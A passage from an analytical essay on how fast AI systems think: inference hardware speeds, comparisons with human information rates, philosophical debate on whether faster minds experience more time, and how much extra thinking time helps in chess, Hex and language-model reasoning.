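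Much higher speeds come from chips that keep the weights beside the arithmetic circuits. The American company Cerebras makes a processor from an entire silicon wafer, about the size of a dinner plate. Cerebras (2026) lists the processor's memory as 44 gigabytes and its bandwidth as 21 petabytes a second, more than 6,000 times an H100's. At that bandwidth, reading the 16 gigabytes of weights that Kimi K2.6 needs for each token would take less than a microsecond. Even if only a fiftieth of the memory were in use at once, it would take under 40 microseconds. Artificial Analysis measured the model on about 20 of these machines at 981 tokens a second, or roughly a millisecond per token, so reading weights can't account for much of the delay any more.

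The design also reduces the trade-off between speed and cost, because each wafer holds different layers, and when one user's token moves on to the next wafer, another user's token can take its place. But serving a large model this way takes up space that other models could use. A Cerebras director told VentureBeat that while the company serves Kimi K2.6, it cannot also offer six other large models.

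OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced the first frontier model from a leading American laboratory to run at this kind of speed. By OpenAI's own figures, GPT-5.6 Sol writes up to 750 tokens a second on Cerebras wafers, 14 times its standard rate. Only selected customers had access at first. Cerebras says the model has the same weights and numerical precision as on the standard service, whereas OpenAI's earlier fast model, GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, was a smaller one. Techzine's *OpenAI swaps Nvidia for Cerebras with GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark* reported that model's speed as over 1,000 tokens a second.

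Nvidia now has a comparable product, based on technology from the chip company Groq. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes a rack of 256 chips with no external memory, a combined bandwidth of 40 petabytes a second and a delay of 350 nanoseconds between chips. Artificial Analysis timed it at 3,431 tokens a second on Gemma 4 31B, a model with 31 billion weights. The next-fastest service reached 870 while also serving other customers, whereas Nvidia's rack handled one request at a time. Nvidia also showed a figure of 10,996 tokens a second on stage, which it labelled self-reported. A large mixture-of-experts model would need more than a thousand of these chips.

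The Canadian start-up Taalas has gone furthest by building a model's weights into the chip itself. Taalas claims over 17,000 tokens a second per user for Llama 3.1 8B, or about 59 microseconds per token. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* calls the chip a technology demonstrator. It can run only that one model, although customers can fine-tune the model with small add-on sets of weights, according to CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator* (2026). The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*, written by a Taalas contractor with little reason to exaggerate the fault, reports that storing the weights in three to six bits each clearly made the answers worse.

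GPUs can also run large models quickly. In May 2025 Artificial Analysis measured 1,038 tokens a second on eight of Nvidia's Blackwell chips running Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights. Cerebras reported the figure because its own machine had just reached 2,522 on the same model. That made Cerebras 2.4 times as fast as the GPUs, compared with 23 times as fast as the median GPU service for Kimi K2.6. Much of the slowness of ordinary services is therefore a commercial choice.

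### Compared with people

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024), the best-known attempt to measure human speed in a common unit, estimates that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information a second. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. An advanced typist types 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. Speech at 160 words a minute, the recommended rate for presentations, carries 13 bits a second.

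Slow fingers do not seem to explain why people process information so slowly. People who solve Rubik's cubes blindfolded first study the cube, which has 4.3 × 10^19 possible arrangements, so memorising one means taking in about 65 bits. One record holder studied the cube for 5.5 seconds, a rate of about 12 bits a second with hardly any movement. A champion at memorising packs of cards reached 18 bits a second.

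By the same method, a model writing 50 tokens a second produces about 190 bits a second, and one writing 750 tokens a second produces about 2,800. But the estimate for people measures their behavior, not how much their brains compute. Zheng and Meister estimate that the senses take in a gigabit a second or more, and they consider the gap between that rate and the rate of behavior unexplained.

In tokens, the typist produces 2.7 a second and the speaker 3.6. A reader who takes in five words a second gets through 6.7.

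| Model | Weights | Service or chip | Tokens per second | Multiple of typist | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion (32 billion per token) | Median GPU service | 43 | 16 | VentureBeat |
| GPT-6 Astra, highest effort | Undisclosed | Standard | 45–54 | 17–20 | Artificial Analysis |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Undisclosed | Standard | 97 | 36 | LLMBase |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Undisclosed | Ultrafast, on Cerebras | Up to 750 (company figure) | 280 | OpenAI |
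| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion (32 billion per token) | Cerebras | 981 | 370 | VentureBeat |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | Nvidia's Groq rack, one request at a time | 3,431 | 1,300 | Tom's Hardware |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | Taalas HC1 | 17,000 (company figure) | 6,400 | Taalas |

Using a typist who copies a manuscript as the human standard overstates how fast people write, because they compose far more slowly than they copy. A writer who finishes a thousand words in an eight-hour day averages about one word every 29 seconds. A model at 50 tokens a second writes a thousand words in 27 seconds, about a thousand times faster. This comparison assumes that the model's first draft is as good as the writer's finished page, which is often false. It also leaves out the thousands of tokens of working that models now commonly produce before they begin an answer.

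### Why a token is not a thought

A language model passes every token, easy or hard, through the same layers, so it has a fixed number of sequential steps per token. When a problem needs more steps, the model has to write out intermediate results and read them back. Developers train reasoning models to do this at length before they answer.

The effort setting has a large effect on speed. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra starts its answer after 2.46 seconds on its lowest setting. On the highest, it takes 214 seconds, according to the firm's *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. At 45 tokens a second, the model could write about 9,600 tokens, or 7,200 words, in that time. On the second-highest setting, it writes at nearly the same rate but finishes a task in the firm's test suite in 9.4 minutes, compared with 19.2 on the highest, and scores 55 instead of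 57.

Models also differ in how much they write to reach the same result. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra used 27,000 output tokens per task (roughly 20,000 words), while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 used 78,000 (roughly 58,000 words) for the same overall score. Fable would have to write almost three times as fast as Astra to finish at the same time. A speedup factor based on tokens per second would overrate a wordy model, and the newest edition of Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* ranks speed in minutes per task.

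### Timing whole tasks

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser or a code compiler, so it also has to wait for those tools. Cerebras compared the Ultrafast and standard modes of GPT-5.6 Sol on work of matched quality. Ultrafast mode produced tokens up to 14 times faster but finished legal, financial and engineering assignments only 5.6 times faster. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, it was 6.9 times faster.

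Amdahl's law gives an estimate of how much of the time in these runs went to writing and how much to waiting. If token speed rose by a factor of 14, writing took 88 per cent of the original time on the assignments and 92 per cent on the exam questions. Infinitely fast writing would then speed up the assignments by a factor of nearly nine at most, unless the tools also became faster. The comparison is a vendor's own, and because 14 is a maximum, the share of time spent waiting may be smaller than estimated.

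Taking fewer steps can speed up an AI system as much as faster chips can. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports simulations in which the model took about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well AI systems operate a computer. GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 minutes per task and succeeded less often.

Calculating a speedup factor, S, requires knowing how long a human takes to do the same task. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, publishes the most quoted figure in this area, which is easy to mistake for a speedup factor. This "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. A model with an eight-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a job that takes a person eight hours, whether it takes ten minutes or two days. Longer horizons mean that models can do harder and longer work, but they don't measure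 S.

The rewrite of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, gives a better idea of speed on a large project. In July 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, reported that 535,496 lines of code had been ported in 11 days, with one engineer overseeing about 50 AI workflows in parallel. If all 50 ran day and night, each finished about 40 lines an hour. A skilled engineer might port 100 to 500 finished lines in an eight-hour day. On these assumptions, the whole operation worked 30 to 160 times as fast as one engineer, but a single workflow worked only 0.6 to 3 times as fast.

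Forty lines of code are about 400 tokens, which a frontier model can write in under ten seconds, so the rest of each hour must have gone on reading the old code, reasoning, testing, correcting and waiting. The Bun example is impressive evidence of throughput, but it gives hardly any support to the idea that a single AI system does long engineering work at many times human speed.

### Ten routes to faster models

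The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2025 that models were still far from any physical limit on speed. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* starts from a demonstration in which a 70-billion-parameter model on Cerebras hardware wrote 1,500 tokens a second and finished a programming task in 1.5 seconds. Branwen lists ten ways to go faster and guesses that together they might cut that time to about 10 milliseconds.

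| Route | Use since then |
|---|---|
| Programming languages designed for models, so that a program takes fewer tokens | No sign of it in the systems above |
| Algorithms that trade extra computing for less delay | Yes: Cerebras, DeepSeek and Nvidia all use or offer "speculative decoding" |
| Shorter written reasoning | In effect: Astra needs a third of GPT-5.6 Sol's tokens on coding tasks |
| Reasoning inside the network, in a few passes, without writing it out | No sign of it in the systems above |
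| Smaller models and fewer bits per weight | Yes: Codex-Spark, and Kimi K2.6 at four bits |
| Higher clock speeds with stronger cooling | Yes: Cerebras CS-4 |
| More specialised chips | Yes: Nvidia's Groq rack |
| Weights wired into the chip | Yes: Taalas HC1 |
| Retraining a model into one mass of logic gates without layers | No sign of it in the systems above |
| Different physics, such as computing with light | No sign of it in the systems above |

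Speculative decoding lets a large model produce more than one token at a time. A small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them together in a single pass. It discards wrong guesses, but when the guesses are right, it has produced several tokens in the time it normally takes to produce one.

Some of these gains come directly from raising the clock speed. Cerebras's newest machine, the CS-4, uses the same generation of wafer as its predecessor but is twice as fast per user. Xie, Shan and Chu (2026), in *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4*, attribute the doubling to more power and a higher clock frequency, and The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system* draws the same conclusion from the specifications. StorageReview's *Cerebras CS-4* cites a company figure of more than 4,400 tokens a second on gpt-oss-120b, a model with 120 billion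 weights. Cerebras also claims more than 1,000 tokens a second on models with over 50 trillion weights, helped by a delay of only two microseconds between wafers.

Companies have tried about six of the ten routes, mostly one or two at a time. Nobody has shown the 150-fold gain that Branwen guessed at, and the gains from different routes may not multiply when combined. For example, a chip with built-in weights already removes most of the memory delay that a smaller model would save. Some routes also reduce quality, as happened with the Taalas chip.

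### What S is now

For fluent writing that needs no reasoning beforehand, S is about 15 to 55 on ordinary services and roughly 300 on the fastest service for a frontier model. Small models reach the thousands. The Taalas chip comes close to the 10,000 that Yudkowsky and Soares propose, but only in writing speed and with a model far less capable than the leading ones.

S is similar for a task that starts with a lot of reading. Kimi K2.6 took 5.6 seconds on Cerebras and 163.7 seconds on Moonshot's own service to read a 10,000-token coding request, reason about it and write a 500-token reply. A person reading five words a second would need 25 minutes just to read the request, which is about 7,500 words, so S was at least about 9 on Moonshot's service and 270 on Cerebras.

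S is lower for professional tasks that need reasoning and tools, and the evidence for them is weaker. Astra takes 19.2 minutes per task, so S would be 3 if a competent person needed an hour for the same work, and 25 if they needed a full working day. Based on the Ultrafast comparison, faster chips could raise that range five- or sixfold. On a software project as large as Bun, S for a single workflow was probably between 0.6 and 3. S may also be close to one for operating a computer through its screen, because an agent has to see the result of each action before choosing the next.

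## Whether a faster mind lives through more time

The claim that a minute would seem like years to a fast machine can mean that the machine does years' worth of thinking in a minute, or that it feels years go by. The second is possible only if the machine has experiences and they take up more felt time when the hardware runs faster. We can time a system to find out whether it does a person's work in a tenth of the time, but this doesn't tell us whether it experiences anything while doing it.

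Forecasts about research, competition and control depend only on how much thinking a machine does, since a rival faces the same output whether or not the machine is conscious. This holds even for the effects of boredom. An emulated person who had to wait 55 subjective years for a teacup would be greatly changed, but engineers could predict the change from how the emulated brain responds to isolation, without deciding whether it felt lonely. Felt time matters ethically because, if fast minds can suffer, it affects how much they suffer and what other people owe them.

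### One life at several speeds

The usual argument that a fast mind lives through more time starts from an emulation. The Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen describes it in *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025) in order to reject it. In the thought experiment, tiny probes record all the activity in the nervous system of a woman called Simone, from birth to death. Programmers then simulate her life several times on hardware with different clock speeds, so that one run takes less than an hour and another takes decades. Because the computations are the same, Simone would seem to have the same childhood, toothaches and old age in every run, and she could never tell how fast the computer was going. If every run is equally good or bad for her, her pains and pleasures must be measured by how long they feel, which is the same in every run, rather than by clock time.

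This argument assumes that experience depends on the sequence of computations, regardless of what carries them out or how fast. Anyone who thinks consciousness requires living tissue will reject the assumption, because on that view a simulated Simone feels nothing at any speed.

Other philosophers object specifically to the claim about speed. Christopher Peacocke imagined a "Speeded-Up Earth", on which everything happens twice as fast as it does here, and argued that its inhabitants would experience duration differently from us. Phillips (2013), in *Perceiving the Passing of Time*, draws the opposite conclusion from the same example. He thinks we perceive only how long one event lasts compared with another or with our own stream of thought. If everything doubles in speed, these ratios stay the same, and so does the experience. David Chalmers has expressed sympathy with this view. Phillips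 concedes, however, that a mind that sped up gradually while awake would need more careful treatment.

Phillips also holds that an experience lasts as long as the event it presents. Someone who hears a singer hold a note for two seconds seems to have a two-second experience. If this rule applied to absolute durations, an emulation running a million times faster could not have the same experience of the note, because it would have only two microseconds for it. Phillips applies the rule to relative durations, which avoids the conflict because the note still lasts for the same amount of thought. An emulation in a virtual world that sped up along with it would therefore notice no difference. Only things outside that world, such as a person walking past a camera, would seem slow to it.

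Mogensen himself objects that even if the experiences in all the runs are exactly alike, the runs may not contain the same amount of welfare. Simone can't tell the runs apart, but to compare them we have to decide which moments correspond. If we match them by clock time, she is dead in one run while still a child in another. If we match them by stage of life, we have already assumed that subjective time is the right measure. It also isn't enough that *some* matching makes the runs indistinguishable. Mogensen imagines a mind with almost no memory that feels a constant pain, first for one second and then for two. Each moment t of the shorter pain feels exactly like moment 2t of the longer one, yet the longer pain is surely worse.

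A defender of subjective time can agree that two seconds of pain are worse than one and still hold that all of Simone's lives are equal. On the same hardware, the longer pain involves twice as much processing, whereas Simone's fast and slow runs involve equal amounts.

The defender might add that a computation is just a series of states. Alan Turing's abstract model of a computer does not specify how long each state lasts, so if the mind is a computation of this kind, its speed should not matter. Mogensen replies that the model is incomplete. Critics of computational theories of mind have long complained that the model leaves out time, and since conscious experience unfolds in time, a full account of experience must include it.

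Pauses are a problem for Mogensen's preference for clock time. If an operator stops the simulation for a week in the middle of a toothache, it would be odd to say that the toothache lasted a week longer, since the computer did nothing that week. An operator could also slow the simulation to a thousandth of its speed by adding a tiny pause after every step, leaving the machine idle 99.9 per cent of the time. If the pain exists only while the machine is working, the slow run contains no more of it than the fast one. Mogensen acknowledges in a note that someone who thinks experience comes in short bursts might say this.

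### The principle of subjective rate of time

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2014) formulated a rule for subjective time, the Principle of Subjective Rate of Time. It holds that when the duration of an experience matters morally in itself, "it is the experience's subjective duration that counts". They offered the principle as an illustration and explicitly did not argue for it.

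Subjective duration, as they use the term, depends on how fast the brain computes, not on a person's impression of how much time has passed. Someone can believe it is one o'clock when it is a quarter past two, and a stimulant can make thoughts race, but in neither case, they say, does the basic speed of the brain's computations change much. In an upload, their word for an emulated person, all processing would speed up together. At a thousand times human speed, an upload would live through about 17 minutes in each second.

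Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask how long such an upload should serve if a court sentences it to four years in prison. Four calendar years would be 4,000 subjective years, while four subjective years would be over in 35 hours. The principle favours the 35 hours as far as the prisoner's suffering is concerned. But a prison term is also meant to protect the public, and this one would protect human victims for less than two days. The same arithmetic applies to rewards, so an hour's holiday would give the upload almost six weeks of rest.

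They also ask whether a fast AI in pain should get relief before a human. If both pains are equally intense and the AI runs a thousand times faster, a ten-minute delay means almost a week of pain for the AI. Under the principle, the AI should come first. Operators could also pause an emulation and look for the fault while it felt nothing, which they can't do with a human patient.

The principle could matter on a much larger scale. Carl Shulman and Bostrom argued in 2021 that digital minds might one day account for most of the well-being in the world, partly because electronic hardware is so fast. But if Hanson is right that a subjective year costs about the same at any speed, faster hardware would fit more happiness or misery into each calendar year without making a subjective year cheaper.

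The opposite rule, that clock time counts, has stranger implications. An operator could make a happy emulation's life a thousand times more valuable by running the same program a thousand times more slowly, at about the same total cost. An overloaded computer would make an emulation's headache worse just by taking longer to simulate it. These results count against Mogensen's view but don't refute it.

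### Is a pain worse if it seems longer?

Lee (2013), in the draft paper *Subjective Duration*, describes a choice between two hour-long pains of the same constant intensity. Just before one of them, all the processing in your brain doubles in speed, so that the hour will be subjectively just like two. Lee thinks common sense favors the hour without the speedup, but argues that no felt property of the pain justifies that choice.

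A mistaken belief about how long a pain lasted can't make it better or worse. In Mogensen's example, a person is in pain for six minutes but always believes it was five, and she is no better off for her mistake. If pain that seems longer is worse, the reason must be how the time felt, which psychologists have rarely studied separately from how long people judge it to be. When they did so with sounds of up to half a minute, people's sense of whether time was passing quickly or slowly had no relation to their estimates of duration.

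Phillips offers one account of felt duration, based on the experiences of accident survivors. A climber who falls for one second may report that the fall seemed to last far longer, although her experience of it presumably ended when she hit the ground. Phillips suggests that the fall seemed long compared with her thoughts because she had unusually many of them in that second. In interviews with people who had believed they were about to die, 78 per cent said the pace of time had changed, nearly always by slowing down, and 68 per cent reported faster thoughts.

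Mogensen finds this account plausible but thinks it makes felt duration unimportant. A toothache is not worse just because more thoughts pass through your mind while you have it. The thoughts might add dread or draw attention to the tooth, but then they make the pain more intense, not longer. This seems right for the climber but is less convincing for a fast emulation, in which the processes that produce the pain speed up along with the thoughts.

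A theory that fits emulations better holds that experience consists of separate frames, like a film, and that each frame feels like one unit of time. Some evidence supports frames in human vision. People looking at a spinning disc in steady light can see it turn backwards, as wheels do in films, which suggests that the eye and brain take samples. Some reviewers of the evidence are not persuaded. If the theory is true, an emulation running at a thousand times human speed would have a thousand times as many frames of pain per second.

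Mogensen asks why the number of frames should matter. A mind with continuous experience seems possible, and it would have no frames to count. If we treated each unbroken stretch of its experience as a single frame, eight hours of pain would be no worse for it than one second. He considers two ways to explain why extra frames might still make a pain worse:

- More frames could reveal peaks that fewer frames average out. Suppose the badness of a pain is the square of its intensity. A pain that alternates between 8 and 2 then has an average badness of 34, whereas a steady pain of 5 has a badness of 25. But this gives no reason to think that a constant pain gets worse with more frames.
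- Experience could go dark between frames, so that extra frames fill the gaps with pain. If each frame lasts x milliseconds and each gap y, this could make a pain at most 1 + y/x times worse. With frames and gaps of equal length, the limit is two. A millionfold increase would require ordinary people to be conscious for only a millionth of their waking lives.

Accepting the explanation based on gaps also means accepting Mogensen's main point, because under that explanation the pain is worse only in that it fills more clock time. He admits that he can't rule out a better theory of felt duration and challenges others to produce one.

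Lee goes further and denies that a stretch of experience has any felt length of its own. He compares two people, Slowly and Quickly. A one-second event feels to Slowly the way a two-second event feels to Quickly. If both are in constant, equally intense pain for five minutes, each moment of Slowly's pain matches a moment of Quickly's. Slowly may have more thoughts in that time, and may look back on the pain as longer, but these are facts about other mental states, not the pain. Lee believes experience over time consists entirely of what happens at each moment, so he concludes that the two pains don't differ in themselves.

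By the same reasoning, Lee concludes that one person would feel no difference between five and fifteen minutes of constant pain. Mogensen treats it as obvious that two seconds of pain are worse than one, but Lee's premises leave it unclear how the difference could show up in experience. Lee accepts that this threatens the ordinary practice of adding up pain, on which nearly every theory of welfare relies. This counts heavily against a theory of how experience fits together in time, because a person who must choose between five and fifteen minutes of agony has about as strong a reason to prefer five as anyone has for any preference.

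If we do add up pain, we can measure a brain emulation's experience in hours of the original brain's activity, however fast the computer runs. This makes subjective time a reasonable measure of an emulation's suffering, although it doesn't prove that clock time is irrelevant. Minds of other designs can't be measured this way because they have no original brain. Lee and Mogensen both doubt that mental activity has natural units, and Mogensen likens comparing amounts of it across different kinds of mind to asking whether more charge has flowed through a wire than water through a pipe.

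### What flickering lights reveal about animals

Animals may already differ in how much time they live through, and biologists measure something that seems relevant, the critical flicker-fusion frequency. This is the rate at which a flickering lamp begins to look steady, about 60 flashes a second for humans. Jason Schukraft compiled values for 70 species in *Does Critical Flicker-Fusion Frequency Track the Subjective Experience of Time?*, a review for the research group Rethink Priorities. They range from about 7 to 200 flashes a second. A leatherback turtle stops seeing flicker at about 15 and a pied flycatcher at about 146.

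The flycatcher's higher threshold suggests, but does not establish, that it lives through 2.4 times as much time as a person does. Small animals with fast metabolisms tend to have high thresholds, which makes evolutionary sense because they can react quickly enough to use the extra detail. If they use that detail to make conscious decisions, the rest of their experience may have to be equally fast.

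But the flicker threshold only measures vision. Your own threshold falls when you dim the lights, yet a fly crossing the room doesn't seem to speed up, and its buzz doesn't rise in pitch. Closely related animals can also have very different thresholds, such as about 20 Hz for geckos and 80 Hz for iguanas. An insect might use fast vision only to trigger reflexes, with no effect on what it feels. A high-speed camera can detect faster flicker than any animal can, and it presumably feels nothing.

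Experiments on people have given mixed results. In one, 20 volunteers at an amusement park fell 31 metres while watching digits that flickered slightly too fast to read. They judged their own falls to have lasted 36 per cent longer than other people's, but they could not read the digits any better. They knew they were safe, which may have made the fall a poor substitute for a real accident. In another study, people who were about to reach for something saw flicker as slower and detected more of the letters that were flashed rapidly.

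Schukraft estimated a 71 per cent chance that species differ in felt time, and a 55 per cent chance that flicker thresholds, under ideal conditions, roughly track any such difference. Multiplying the two gives about a 39 per cent chance that both are true. He warned against using the thresholds as they stand to weigh one animal's welfare against another's. In a companion article, he reported that only a handful of studies had tried to examine differences in felt time directly in humans, and none had done so in other animals.

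### Language models and elapsed time

Whether language models have any experiences is unsettled. If they do, they relate to time differently from a person or an emulation, because a model computes only while it reads or writes messages. Unless the software adds a timestamp, the model receives the same text whether the user replies after two seconds or two weeks.

*Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) describes this as an alternation between standby and active states, and distinguishes wall-clock time from "token time", which advances only as the model writes. In principle, a model could estimate how long it had been writing by counting its tokens, but only if it knew its speed. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-5.6 Sol would take about 56 seconds to write 3,000 tokens in standard mode and about four in Ultrafast mode. Both modes use the same weights, and the model can't tell from the count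 alone which one it is in.

Models estimate their own speed poorly. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) tested four families of models on 68 tasks. Before starting, the models overestimated how long they would take by a factor of four to seven, often predicting minutes for work that took seconds. When a task's description made it sound harder or easier than it was, the models could not reliably pick which of two tasks would take longer, and GPT-5 was right on only 18 per cent of such pairs. Their estimates after finishing were too high or too low by about a factor of ten. The predictions of minutes suggest that the models rely on what they have learned about how long people take.

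As a result, agents may ignore the time that has passed between steps and act on out-of-date information or repeat a search needlessly. One remedy is to supply the time from outside, as *ChronoState* (2026) does with a hidden numerical signal, separate from the prompt text, to help a model decide whether earlier information is still usable.

These results measure judged duration, not felt duration. The person who thought her six minutes of pain lasted five still felt all six. Similarly, we can't tell from how accurately a model judges its running time whether it has experiences that last.

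It is also unclear how to measure a language model's subjective time. We can measure an emulation's in hours of the original brain's activity, but a language model has no original. Counting tokens would imply that a wordy model lives through more time than a concise one that solves the same problem. Counting passes through the network gives a different answer, because speculative decoding lets a large model produce the same text in fewer passes. If a model did suffer while writing a page, its operators would not know whether a faster chip had made the suffering shorter for the model or only fit the same experience into less clock time.

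## What more thinking time buys

A fast machine can use its extra time to think whether or not it feels that time pass, but how much it gains depends on what kind of mind it is. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) asked whether a dog's mind, sped up enough to live through a thousand years, would ever arrive at an insight that a human could have. At a million times normal speed, the thousand years would take about nine hours. Vinge evidently expected the answer to be no. He used "weak superhumanity" for a human-level mind that merely ran fast and "strong superhumanity" for something he thought profoundly different but found hard to describe. He complained that most speculation about superintelligence considered only the weak kind.

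A sped-up dog may be a poor guide to what a fast human-level mind could do, because people can write down what they work out and build on it later, and dogs can't. Hardly anyone can multiply two twenty-digit numbers in their head, but anyone who knows long multiplication can do it on paper with 400 small products and some addition. A fast human-level mind could also check its work for mistakes and write software to do what its own memory could not. Human history is rough evidence that the gains from working this way accumulate. People 19,000 years ago had brains much like ours, and since then such brains have produced farming, calculus and computers. At a millionfold speedup, a mind would experience 19,000 years in about a week, although human history also involved billions of people who could test their ideas in the world.

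Nobody can yet run an experiment that changes only the thinking time of a human-level mind. Researchers can run smaller experiments of this kind on game-playing programs and language models.

### Chess

Chess players' strength is measured in Elo points. A player with a 100-point lead has an expected score of 64 per cent, and a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. In 2016, members of the computer-chess forum TalkChess discussed a test in which the program Komodo 9.3 played matches of 3,000 games against itself, with one side given twice as long to think as the other. Eight doublings raised the time from ten seconds a side for the whole game to about 43 minutes. *Doubling of time control* gives the running total of Elo points gained, from which the gain at each doubling can be calculated.

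| Thinking time | Gain from the latest doubling (Elo) | Total gain (Elo) |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 144 | 144 |
| 4× | 133 | 277 |
| 8× | 112 | 389 |
| 16× | 101 | 490 |
| 32× | 93 | 583 |
| 64× | 73 | 656 |
| 128× | 59 | 715 |
| 256× | 51 | 766 |

The first doubling gave the side with more time an expected score of about 70 per cent, and the eighth only 57. A forum member fitted a curve to these results, also in *Doubling of time control*. It predicts gains of 33, 20, 11 and 7 points from the next four doublings, with the total gain levelling off near 863. If the curve is right, a 256-fold speedup gives Komodo nearly nine-tenths of the gain from a millionfold speedup. Programs have become much stronger since then and have even less to gain. In *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, Blass estimates that a doubling used to be worth about 70 points and is now worth almost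 nothing for the best programs.

Some of this decline comes from chess itself. John Kominek, who posted his own experiments in *The future of computer chess* in late 2025, points out that a chess game is short. Once two programs make only about one mistake in a thousand moves, nearly all their games end in draws, and better thinking no longer shows in the results. If games lasted a million moves, there could be further classes of player above today's best. The size of the gain also depends on the openings and opponents the tester chooses. The Komodo figures are therefore good evidence that returns to time can fall steeply, but we can't use them to estimate how steeply returns fall in physics or politics.

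Kominek also compared five versions of Stockfish, doubling the number of positions each could examine per move. The oldest version gained at most 100 points from a doubling, while Stockfish 16 gained up to 319 at very low position counts. A better program gained more from the same extra time until it neared the ceiling. Kominek concluded that better software had added much more to playing strength than faster hardware had.

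Chess programs offer one measure of how much extra time makes up for worse software. *Useful data*, a collection of the Stockfish project's test results, compares Stockfish 14 with the later Stockfish 17. In games of about ten seconds a side, the older program needs six times as long to play equally well. In games of a minute a side, it needs about sixteen times as long, though that figure is partly extrapolated because the older program was still losing with eight times as long. Over this range, the older program needs a larger speed advantage to keep up as games get longer.

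A better method can help more than a supercomputer. Deep Blue needed special hardware to beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but according to *Measuring hardware overhang*, today's Stockfish reaches the same level on an ordinary PC from 1994. This is the best reply to Vinge that chess offers. A fast human-level mind that had to play Kasparov could, unlike a dog's mind, spend its extra centuries writing Stockfish instead of looking further ahead.

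### Hex

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured the trade-off between thinking time and training in the board game Hex. Two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, each trying to connect two opposite sides. Jones trained about 200 neural networks with AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns by playing against itself. To choose a move, the program searches a tree of possible continuations, guided by the network. A larger tree takes longer to search, so its size is a measure of thinking time.

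On a nine-by-nine board, ten times as much training let the program play equally well with about one-fifteenth as much search. Jones was surprised that one could replace the other so easily. His explanation was that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them.

The exchange rate does not hold indefinitely, so a millionfold increase in thinking time would not be worth the roughly 126,000 times as much training that the rate implies. Jones varied the search from one position to 512, and the strength of any one network followed an S-shaped curve, with little to gain after the steep part. A poorly trained network can therefore make up some of the difference from a well-trained one by searching for longer, but it needs more training to catch up.

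### Longer reasoning in language models

Developers can set how much a language model writes before it answers, so the benefit of extra reasoning is fairly easy to measure. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, cites DeepSeek's figures for its V4.1-Flash model. Raising the effort setting from 25 to 100 used about 2.5 times as many tokens and increased the average score on eight reasoning tests from 67.1 to 76.3 per cent, removing a little over a quarter of the errors. GPT-6 Astra's highest setting doubles the time per task but adds only two points.

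The gain from more thinking time depends on how hard a problem is for the model. On two sets of relatively easy maths problems, *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) found that thinking beyond 256 tokens brought no further benefit. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that more computing also cannot solve a problem beyond a model's powers of deduction. It plotted the accuracy of 19 models against the computing they used per question. Accuracy rose by about the same number of percentage points with each doubling of computing, then levelled off. This is weaker evidence than a test that gives one model more and more time, because each point on the plots is a different model.

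*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports a test of that kind. Whenever the model was about to end its reasoning, the software stopped it and added the word "Wait", up to six times. Accuracy rose, but only up to a point. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) used a similar method on three small models and found that prolonged thinking could make them less accurate. One possible reason appears in *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026), which argues that models asked for one new answer after another commonly fall into "attractors", where they repeat earlier answers and stop exploring. A person stuck on a crossword clue also tends to repeat the same guesses, but can put the puzzle down and come back the next day. A fast mind would need some equivalent of that break, or it could spend most of its subjective centuries on the same few ideas.

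Despite these failures, extra reasoning can sometimes make up for a very large difference in size. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026), a survey, reports that a model with one billion weights can outperform one with 405 billion on maths tests if it has enough computing to spend on each question. A better model can also do at once what a weaker one has to reason out at length, much as Jones's well-trained networks could manage with a smaller search. *Think Fast* (2026) tested models that had to answer without written reasoning. GPT-5.5 had an even chance of success on tasks that take a person about three minutes, although this estimate is very uncertain, with a range of 0.8 to 62 minutes. The older reasoning model o3-mini writes about 1,500 tokens to work through tasks at that level.

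People may gain more than machines from long periods of work. RE-Bench, which METR published in 2024, gave AI agents and human experts the same machine-learning engineering problems. The agents did better when both had two hours, but the people did better with more time. Faster hardware would have let those agents do more in two hours, but they would also have sooner reached the point where extra time helped them less than it helped people. Later agents have worked on far longer projects, such as the port of Bun, though as a supervised group. A speedup factor measured on a short task need not apply to a long one, because two minds can gain different amounts from the same extra hour.

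### One fast mind or a million slow ones

An operator with enough hardware for a million years of thinking per calendar year could run one mind at a million times human speed, a thousand minds at a thousand times human speed, or a million minds at human speed. The total amount of thinking is the same in each case, but what each arrangement can finish depends on how much of the work has to be done in sequence.

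Let W be the total work in a project, measured in years of one person's thinking, and let D be the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. With N minds, each at speed S, the project takes at least

time ≥ the larger of W / (N × S) and D / S

Extra minds reduce only the first of these, and they stop helping once N reaches W/D. Extra speed reduces both.

| Project | One mind at 1,000,000× | 1,000 minds at 1,000× | 1,000,000 minds at 1× |
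|---|---|---|---|
| A proof in 1,000 steps, each taking a month and needing the last | 44 minutes | 1 month | 83 years |
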